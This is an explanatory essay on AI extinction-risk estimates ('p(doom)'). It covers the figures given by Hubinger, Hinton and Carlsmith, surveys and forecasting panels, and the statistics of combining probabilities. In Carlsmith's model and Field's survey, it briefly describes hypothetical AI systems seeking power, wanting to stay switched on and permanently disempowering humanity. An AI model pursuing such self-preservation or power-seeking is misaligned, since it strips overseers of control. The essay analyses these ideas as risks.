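# Whether single-number estimates of AI catastrophe probability overstate the evidence

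## The published percentages and the charge against them

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control. People usually state it as a single percentage. AI researchers have exchanged such figures for years, and in September 2026 one reached the general public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

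Hubinger was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. According to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger agreed with Coxon but rated the risk from present models as low. He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which might arise once AI systems start to improve themselves. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning it. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how AI would wipe people out. The post therefore gave an outcome, a deadline and a number, but did not show how he derived the number. The number was also only a lower bound, since "more than 10%" is consistent with a belief of either 11% or 80%.

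Coxon's thread drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that some people saw Hubinger's reply as a communications blunder, while others saw it as fear marketing by a company weeks away from going public. Axios suggested, more charitably, that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas hardly anyone outside would accept such odds from a plane or a drug.

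Hubinger's figure was not unusual for the field. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% when asked for his p(doom), a term he said he hated, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The day after Hubinger's post, the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for foundational work on neural networks, about the claim. Hinton said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and added, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes both remarks, but the reporter's summary changes his 10% to "over" 10%.

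*“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the same interview Hinton called a figure of only 1% foolish. This is consistent with nobody knowing how to make the estimate, because evidence can be good enough to rule out some figures and still too poor to pick one from the rest. Hinton seems to hold roughly this view. In March 2023, when a CBS interviewer asked him to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and placed it between zero and 100 percent, according to a post titled *Geoffrey Hinton*. By April 2025 he said that the chance of AI taking control from people was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and offered 10% to 20% as a "wild guess", as quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

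### Different events, different deadlines

Much of the apparent disagreement between these figures comes from the word "doom". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Hubinger's statement is the clearest of those above because it specifies both an outcome (everyone dead) and a time limit (ten years). Amodei's "really, really badly" specifies neither. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restates his 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is much more definite than what he said. The institute's own forecasts are for a different outcome, a global catastrophe, which it defines as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

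The meaning of Hinton's "10% to 20%" has shifted even more. In late 2024, HotHardware's *Godfather Of AI Says Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Humanity In 30 Years* gave it as the chance of an AI apocalypse within 30 years. In the 2025 interview it was the chance that AI systems "take over", and by October 2026 it was the chance of extinction in the coming decades. His sense of the timing also changed considerably over the same period. He told the BBC that he used to think of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer.

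The probability of an AI takeover and the probability of human extinction are different quantities, because a takeover need not kill everyone. Someone who thinks a takeover has a 20% chance, and that half of all takeovers would end in extinction, can truthfully answer "20%" to an interviewer who asks about takeover and "10%" to one who asks only about extinction by takeover.

It can also be unclear what someone is assuming when they give a p(doom). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Someone who doubts that anyone will soon build superintelligence could agree with Christiano and still report a low p(doom). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, also quotes him on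 the unconditional danger. Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but gave no percentage.

*There's a new chart template that is better than "P(doom)"*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes stating two numbers: the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can do), and the probability of doom given AGI. One contributor observes that a person who expects AGI to come late and to be hard to align will give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Another complains that the usual figure treats the risk as fixed, leaving out what people do about it. The probability might be very different with effective regulation than with none, and a speaker who gives one percentage averages over both cases without saying so.

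Two people's estimates, such as 5% and 25%, may not show whether they disagree, because each person may have a different event, deadline or set of conditions in mind. Speakers can fix this, at least in principle, by specifying all three. The objection that is harder to answer is that the evidence would still not support the number.

### Credence and the weight of evidence

Explaining that complaint requires some vocabulary from the philosophy of probability. A *credence* is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If careful testing has shown that a coin is fair, your credence that the next toss lands heads should be 0.5. Now suppose a second coin comes from a workshop that makes bent coins. It may favour heads or tails, slightly or heavily, and you have no idea which. Many people would again say 0.5, because you have no more reason to expect heads than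 tails.

The two answers match but rest on different *weights of evidence*, meaning how much relevant evidence there is, as opposed to which way it points. If you toss each coin ten times and get ten heads, your estimate for the tested coin should stay at about 0.5, with the run put down to luck, while your estimate for the bent coin should rise a lot. If you began by treating every possible bias of the bent coin as equally likely, then after *h* heads in *n* tosses, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next toss as (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten heads in ten tosses gives 11/12, or about 0.92. Philosophers say that the credence about the tested coin has more *resilience*, meaning that further evidence or thought is less likely to shift it.

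Some philosophers think 0.5 is the wrong answer for the bent coin. They think you should instead have an *imprecise credence*, a state of belief represented by a set of probabilities, often a range, rather than a single number. For the bent coin, the set might run from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1, and someone with this credence does not favour the midpoint. Epistemologists disagree about whether thin evidence requires imprecise credences, and many people assign 0.5 to both coins and mention the difference in weight of evidence separately.

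The AI case resembles the bent coin more than the tested one. The behaviour of existing systems and arguments about what more capable ones would do are relevant evidence, but nobody has a record of past civilizations that built superintelligence. Hinton told the BBC that the risk is hard to estimate because people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. An actuary's 10%, drawn from thousands of similar cases, and Hubinger's "more than 10%" both express a degree of credence, but the actuary's figure has a far greater weight of evidence behind it, which a percentage alone doesn't show.

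### Three charges

With these terms it becomes possible to separate three charges that critics of p(doom) often run together.

The charge that these percentages overstate the evidence can mean three things. The first is that the speaker's belief is more exact than the evidence allows, since nothing known in 2026 singles out 10% over 4% or 30%, and so nobody should be at 10%. The second is that stating the number publicly misleads listeners, who will assume that an eminent scientist's percentage came from a calculation or a body of data when it didn't. The third is that the figure is too high.

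Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made more than one of these charges. When the interviewer Ezra Klein raised Hinton's 10% estimate, Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He was mostly objecting to presenting the number as scientific because a scientist gave it. A few days earlier, he had disputed the level of risk, telling CBS that there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 brings the end of the world (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

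Huang was presumably speaking loosely, and an end of the world in 2030 is a narrower event than extinction at some point in the next decade. Still, 0% is an exact figure too, and a more demanding one than 10%. A credence of zero is certainty that something will not happen, and under the standard rule for revising probabilities no later evidence can raise it. If the evidence is too thin for 10%, it is too thin for zero. Somebody who wants to show that the risk is negligible needs an argument about AI; a complaint about missing data will not do the job. (Huang's suggestion that people who issue the warnings have ulterior motives is a separate matter again. It could be true of a speaker whose number was well supported, and Nvidia has its own interest in how the public feels about AI.)

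In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) asks what a sensible estimate would even look like, and suggests that people who find the question too tangled just make up a number. He still counts preventing AI from killing everyone among the subjects that deserve serious conversation, but doubts that trading percentages is a good way to begin it. Someone could share that doubt and still be quite frightened of AI.

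A researcher's public estimate can also sound more certain than the belief behind it. For example, a researcher who privately cannot narrow the chance down beyond "somewhere from 1% to 40%" might say "10%" on television because the host insists on a number. That statement would be misleading even though the researcher's belief is suitably modest. Hinton is closer to the opposite case, since he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess from gut feeling. His choice of 10% to 20% is still open to objection, but he has hardly hidden where it came from. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), which draws on an interview in *The Guardian*, Hinton similarly answered Huang that he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling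 over. The disclaimer helps his case more than the comparison does, since a figure like that for a car would normally rest on tests or crash records.

The charges about belief and about the statement do not depend on the risk being low. Suppose that after decades of research, a much better-informed observer puts the 2026 risk at 40%. Hinton's 10% would then have been far too low, but it could still have been more exact than his knowledge at the time justified, and listeners could still have mistaken it for the output of a model that did not exist. Overstating the evidence and overstating the risk are separate faults, so a critic who proves that the numbers lack support has not shown that people are safe. Defenders also need more than proof of grave danger to justify any particular percentage.

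### Three meanings of "range"

Critics of single-number estimates often ask for a range instead. "Range" has at least three meanings in this dispute, and the bent coin example shows how much they can differ.

Three different ranges can describe the same evidence about a coin of unknown bias. If a hundred people reason from symmetry and all put the probability of heads at 0.5, the *spread across forecasters* is zero. An *interval for a better-informed estimate* shows where one of those people expects her estimate would end up if she learned the coin's exact bias. If she treats every bias as equally likely, her 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.95, even though all the forecasters agree. A philosopher who rejects the 0.5 altogether may instead give an *imprecise credence* that covers everything from 0 to 1.

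When the Forecasting Research Institute asked four AI models for the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050, each returned a single estimate, and these ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. That range shows how much the estimates differ but doesn't measure how well the evidence supports any of them. A narrow range isn't necessarily a sign of strong evidence either, because people can agree closely as a result of reading the same essays.

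One person can hold both a point estimate and an interval for what her estimate would be if she were better informed. Someone at 10% might think that years of research would have a four-in-five chance of lowering her estimate to 3% and a one-in-five chance of raising it to 38%. The average of those two results, weighted by their chances, is 10%. If she expected on average to end up higher, she would already have reason to raise her estimate. She can therefore report "10%, but I could easily end up at 3% or 38%" without contradiction. A person with an imprecise credence makes the stronger claim that no single figure represents her current view.

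Hinton's "10% to 20%" could be an imprecise credence or a rough interval for where a better estimate would lie, and it is unclear from his interviews which he means. He rejects the idea of having a single credence only if he means the first. Similarly, a critic who asks Hubinger for a range "instead of" a number may be asking him to change his belief or only to say how far it might move.

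## How the estimates are collected and how far apart they lie

Hinton gave a personal figure in interviews, and Hubinger gave one in a social media post. Survey organizers can at least specify the event and the deadline and ask everyone the same question. The answers still vary widely, and the single number that newspapers report depends heavily on whom the organizers asked, how they worded the question and how they combined the answers.

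### The forecasts of 2026

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, contains the latest forecasts from a large group. The institute has surveyed this group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), repeatedly since June 2025. The panel began with more than 300 experts (computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists), about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments made up mostly of short-range political and economic questions.

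In the ninth wave of questions, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a global catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists also answered on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid, producing AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the experts' median answers. The last row comes from a separate project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts.

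| Probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' median estimate for 2050 and for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and for 2030 it is about twelve times as high. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

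An expert's overall probability should be an average of her conditional ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each kind of progress is. LEAP's first report, in late 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. These figures don't supply those weights, because the panel had been asked to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

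Those two quantities can be very different. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that every panellist chooses it and a 77% chance that none does. Both should answer "23%", although the first is sure that most of the panel will reject "rapid". After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will pick the rapid scenario. The original report had presented a forecast of other people's opinions as a probability about AI, and readers could not have detected the error from the figure alone.

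The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses AI models instead of human respondents. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. At the launch in September, the four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute picked them for their scores on a general index of AI capability. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the models' probabilities.

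For 2050 the lowest of the four forecasts was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, which is the average of the middle two forecasts, so those two add up to 12%. Since neither can exceed 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. Three models are therefore fairly close together and Opus 5 is well below them, which the range alone doesn't show. It is hard to tell how much weight the agreement among the three deserves. Models from two companies, trained on overlapping text and searching the same web, are hardly independent, and they may well find the human panels' published figures.

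The models' median estimate for 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' median on a similar question. The best models now do about as well as superforecasters on short-range questions, but that accuracy may not extend to forecasts of a catastrophe decades away.

### Smaller catastrophes, larger percentages

In the same wave, the LEAP experts also estimated the probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Their median was 62%, against 2% for the global catastrophe, which required more than 800 million deaths. The people, date and method were the same for both estimates. The superforecasters' median for the smaller event was 70%, and the public's was 35%.

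MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports much higher estimates than LEAP. In late 2025, researchers surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers over several rounds and can revise its judgments between them. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Their mean estimates gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations take no new measures specific to AI. LEAP's median for 2030 was 0.3%.

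Most of this difference may come from how catastrophe is defined rather than from disagreement about AI. In the MIT study, "catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A total surveillance state also counts on the severity scale published by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university. The 24 risks include false information, inequality and environmental damage as well as weapons and dangerous capabilities.

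Reported losses from online crime give a sense of how high the financial bar is. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and the LEAP experts' median forecasts for 2031 were $46 billion with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. Each figure covers one year in one country's records, though AI would cause only part of the losses. Someone could put the chance of $100 billion in AI-related losses within five years well above 10% and still think human extinction very unlikely.

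A reader also cannot add up the 18 risks. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If a single chain of events would set off all of them together, it would be 10%. Many of the categories overlap, so the probability these experts would give to at least one catastrophe presumably lies between those figures. The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, they put five of the 24 risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

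### The 2022 tournament

Published estimates of this kind are older than the panels. In 2020, Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed 67 claims about the likelihood of existential hazards, including AI. They complained that people in the field kept citing poorly made estimates when better methods existed. Seth Baum replied that the better methods generally take more work.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organizers brought together superforecasters and experts on various global risks and asked them about nuclear weapons, disease and AI. Participants received background material, including earlier estimates, and had to write out their reasons. They then argued in teams and could earn money for persuading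 others.

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports median forecasts for the end of the century. "Catastrophe" again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.1%. For extinction by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, so both groups apparently thought most such catastrophes would leave survivors.

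The ratio between the two groups' estimates was larger for nearer dates, even though the near future is easier to foresee. For extinction by 2050, the experts' median of 1.1% was about 36 times the superforecasters' 0.03%. For 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a factor of 200. Perhaps both groups thought extinction by 2030 was very unlikely but had no common way to turn that judgment into a number.

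Answers varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about human extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. When experts and superforecasters were pooled, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was roughly one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

Even the ranking of the risks depends on which part of the distribution of forecasts is compared. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was five times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons. But *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament data, found the reverse among the lowest non-zero forecasts, where the 5th percentile for nuclear weapons was about seven times that for AI.

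Months of argument changed few minds. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI work on the question together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. When the organizers asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between the groups fell from more than 160 to 32 for this less demanding event, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how completely a disaster would destroy humanity.

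### Three wordings of one question

The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is also older than LEAP and had far more expert respondents. It went to everyone the team could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people replied in October 2023. Respondents who were asked specifically about extinction saw one of three wordings, chosen at random.

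| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Mean | Median | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 19.9 points |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, from the lower quartile (with a quarter of the answers below it) to the upper quartile (with a quarter above). For the first wording, the lower quartile must lie between zero and the median of 5%, so the upper quartile is between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of these researchers therefore gave an answer of roughly 20% or more, and about half gave 5% or less.

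The median estimate for extinction through loss of control of advanced AI was twice the median for extinction from future AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one of the ways those advances might cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. No individual was inconsistent, because nobody saw both wordings, but the two random groups were inconsistent with each other. The same thing had happened in the 2022 edition of the survey. A likely explanation is that naming a particular way for things to go wrong makes it easier to imagine.

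For another question, respondents had to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans will someday exist, and divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for outcomes as bad as extinction was only 9%, even though that assumption should, if anything, raise estimates of disaster. The median was again 5%. Having to assign some of the 100% to good outcomes probably lowered some people's estimates.

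A study of the public run alongside the XPT found a far larger effect of wording. titotal discusses it at length in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. When researchers asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, they first mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then had people complete "1 in X". The median became 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

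titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, thinks that people latched on to the numbers in front of them. The lightning example may have pulled the second answer down. Equally, the request for a percentage may have pushed the first one up, because hardly anyone uses percentages below 1% in everyday life. At least one of the answers must be wrong by orders of magnitude. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers, who have more quantitative training, might resist the effect better, but they did not test this.

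In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large-scale survey of experts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Smaller and more specialized groups have answered similar questions since 2023. In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders in work on such risks, gave a median of 25%, a mean of 34%, and quartiles of 14% and 50% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In LEAP's ninth wave, a much broader panel estimated the probability of a different event. Its median of 5% by 2100 happens to match the 5% that Grace and colleagues found in the 2023 survey, but a permanent loss of human control in which nobody died would count only towards the 2023 figure.

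### What a median hides

If five forecasters answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 2%, 30% and 60%, their median is 2%. Five others who answer 1.5%, 1.8%, 2%, 2.2% and 3% have the same median. A newspaper could report "experts say 2%" in both cases, though in the first case only one forecaster gave that answer and the other four answers differ from it by a factor of at least 15.

The mean of the scattered group is 18.4%, and nearly all of that comes from the two high answers. The mean is barely affected by differences among the low answers, and would hardly change if the 0.01% answer were one in a billion. The median does not depend on how extreme the high answers are. The same 1,321 researchers' answers can therefore be reported as "AI experts put the risk at 5%" or "AI experts put the risk at 16%", and a writer can choose the figure that suits their view.

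The medians of several questions may also fail to describe any one person's view, because a different respondent can be in the middle each time. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore calculated the share of all catastrophic risk that each LEAP expert attributed to AI, then took the median of those shares. The median share was about two-thirds if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

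Publishing the quartiles fixes much of this, but it can also encourage the opposite mistake of treating a panel's spread as the range each member ought to believe. Suppose half of a panel says 1% and half says 20%. The two groups may have different evidence, and sharing it should then bring their estimates closer together. Or they may have the same evidence and weigh it differently, which fits the XPT, where extensive discussion changed the estimates very little. Sarma et al. likewise report that colleagues with similar training and the same data often disagree widely about the risk.

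If one camp estimates 1% and another 20%, it does not follow that anyone's credence should be "1% to 20%". Someone in the low camp can examine the other side's reasons, find them bad and stay at 1%. She can also decide that the other side is as likely to be right as she is and move to the average, 10.5%, which is just as exact. To conclude that her credence should be imprecise, we need a further premise, roughly that the shared evidence permits both 1% and 20% and gives her no good reason to choose between them or average them. That may be true in the case of AI, but the spread of estimates is not enough to show it.

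The spread affects how far an outsider should trust a forecaster picked at random, because the probability the evidence best supports, if there is one, cannot be close to both 0.1% and 30%. Grace and colleagues similarly argue that when their respondents' answers differ this much, only a limited number can be near the truth.

### Two pictures of AI

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. About two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics. Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements and how familiar they were with various technical concepts, rather than asking for a percentage.

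The answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. If this division is real, two experts who report 0.1% and 30% may be picturing different kinds of machine, so telling them each other's numbers would accomplish little.

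Many respondents did not know the arguments that the worried group finds persuasive. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

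Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature, which is possible, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Participants' opinions barely changed after they read a short text during the survey, in most cases a warning about dangerous technology. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme, so their differences from the other participants may partly reflect the habits of one community.

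The two clusters are not entirely opposed, though. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone who keeps hearing estimates of 25% but believes the probability is 2% could consistently hold both views.

### Who enters the field and who answers

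Critics often suspect that the published numbers run high because of who produces them. A person who thinks the danger negligible is unlikely to spend a career on it, so a survey of AI safety researchers, or of people at a summit on existential risk, draws on a group self-selected for concern. The audience at a public event can be self-selected too. Before an event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the question about future AI advances, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this result and the researchers' 5% to self-selection and other differences between the groups, changes in the question and its format, and more than two years of AI progress.

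Lists of individual p(doom) figures in the press also leave out many of the lowest estimates, because sceptics often decline to give a number. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, would say only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. Dropouts can skew a panel too. About half of the experts left the XPT before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed through months of forecasting extinction may not be typical of their fields.

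The act of estimating may itself push some estimates up. titotal imagines a man who knows almost nothing about supervolcanoes and has to give the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his guess is about 700 times too high. titotal also describes how a prominent thinker's early guess can spread when later forecasters defer to it and their agreement looks like independent support.

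Other biases would push the figures down. titotal's list includes the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present and the wish to avoid distressing information. A survey of AI authors mostly reaches people who build these systems for a living, and they would find it uncomfortable to conclude that their own work might kill everyone. If unfamiliarity explains part of the scepticism that Field found, some low answers come from people who have never encountered the main arguments. A worried group is also not necessarily mistaken, since some of its members presumably entered the field because they had examined the arguments and found them sound.

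Grace and colleagues tried to limit nonresponse bias by keeping their invitation vague about the subject and offering $50 for a response. They received replies from 15% of the working addresses. They checked for bias and found no sign of any large enough to change the results much, which matters because the 85% who did not reply could in principle have moved the median almost anywhere. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Thinking about the risk may raise people's estimates, or people with high estimates may think about it more, and surveying each person only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

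## What happens to uncertainty when an estimate is multiplied up from steps

Most survey respondents give an overall probability without recording how they reached it. A few researchers have instead broken the catastrophe into steps, estimated the probability of each and multiplied the results. Readers can then see which step they disagree with and calculate how errors in the steps affect the total. Even slight errors in the steps change the total a lot.

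Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered one route to disaster, in which people build AI systems with faulty objectives, the systems seek power because it helps with almost any objective, and humans permanently lose control. He called the systems APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware), meaning that they outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

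The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given that the first has happened*, or P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). If a town has a 50% chance of building a bridge, and the finished bridge would have a 10% chance of collapsing, the chance of a collapse is 5%. Carlsmith applied this rule to six premises about the period up to 2070.

| Premise, assuming that all the earlier ones are true | Probability | Running product |
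|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
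| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises, though he called this adjustment "especially unprincipled". In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave only the new total, so readers cannot tell which steps changed.

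Joe Carlsmith openly claimed little precision for his 5% estimate. He wanted readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" and thought his premises were too loosely worded for a prediction market. He gave figures anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" would tell people less about his view and make it harder for them to disagree with him productively. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. By his own account, then, the 5% could easily change. But he put the range in a footnote and the 5% in the abstract, where it is much easier to quote.

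### Ten points either way

If Carlsmith's estimate for every step was ten percentage points too high, the corrected product is 0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85, or about 1.6%. If every estimate was ten points too low, it is 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1, or about 12.7%. (The last step can rise by only five points, to 100%.) Hardly anyone would claim to know these probabilities to within ten points, yet errors of that size make the higher total nearly eight times the lower one.

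A ten-point change to a step affects the product most when the step's estimate is low. Lowering a step from 40% to 30% cuts the product by a quarter, while lowering one from 95% to 85% cuts it by only about a tenth. If only the two 40% steps change, the total is 2.9% with both at 30% and 8.0% with both at 50%.

The extremes of 1.6% and 12.7% require all six errors to go in the same direction. If each step is instead equally likely to move up or down by these amounts, independently of the others, there are 64 equally likely combinations, and only one produces each extreme. Because independent errors partly cancel, 52 of the 64 give a total between 2.5% and 8%. The average of all 64 is 5.0%.

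One person's errors are often not independent, though. Someone who underrates how hard it is to control AI will probably estimate too low a probability for several of the later steps. Carlsmith said his own figures might all be too high, because he had mostly discussed these issues with people who worried about them and because he sensed that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He tried to allow for both but said this was difficult.

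The calculation shows how sensitive the total is to its inputs. It doesn't show that Carlsmith should have replaced 5% with a range, because 5% could still have been his best single estimate. Whether he should have used a range depends on what a person should do with several possible probabilities at once.

### Averaging over possible probabilities

Someone might give equal weight to two views of AI, one on which the chance of disaster is 0.1% and another on which it is 20%. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of these two numbers is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.4%.

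A less dramatic case makes it clearer which average she should bet on. A factory makes equal numbers of good machines, with a 0.1% chance of breaking on any run, and bad machines, with a 20% chance. You cannot tell them apart. Out of 2,000 machines, you should expect one of the 1,000 good ones and 200 of the 1,000 bad ones to break on their first run, which is 10.05% of the total. The geometric mean of the two chances is only 1.41%. If you relied on it and charged $1.41 for a guarantee that pays $100 if a machine breaks on its first run, you would lose more than $8 per guarantee on average.

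The geometric mean also fails a simpler test, which is that the chances of a machine breaking and not breaking should add up to 100%. The two possible values for not breaking are 99.9% and 80%, and their geometric mean is 89.4%. Adding the 1.4% for breaking gives less than 91%.

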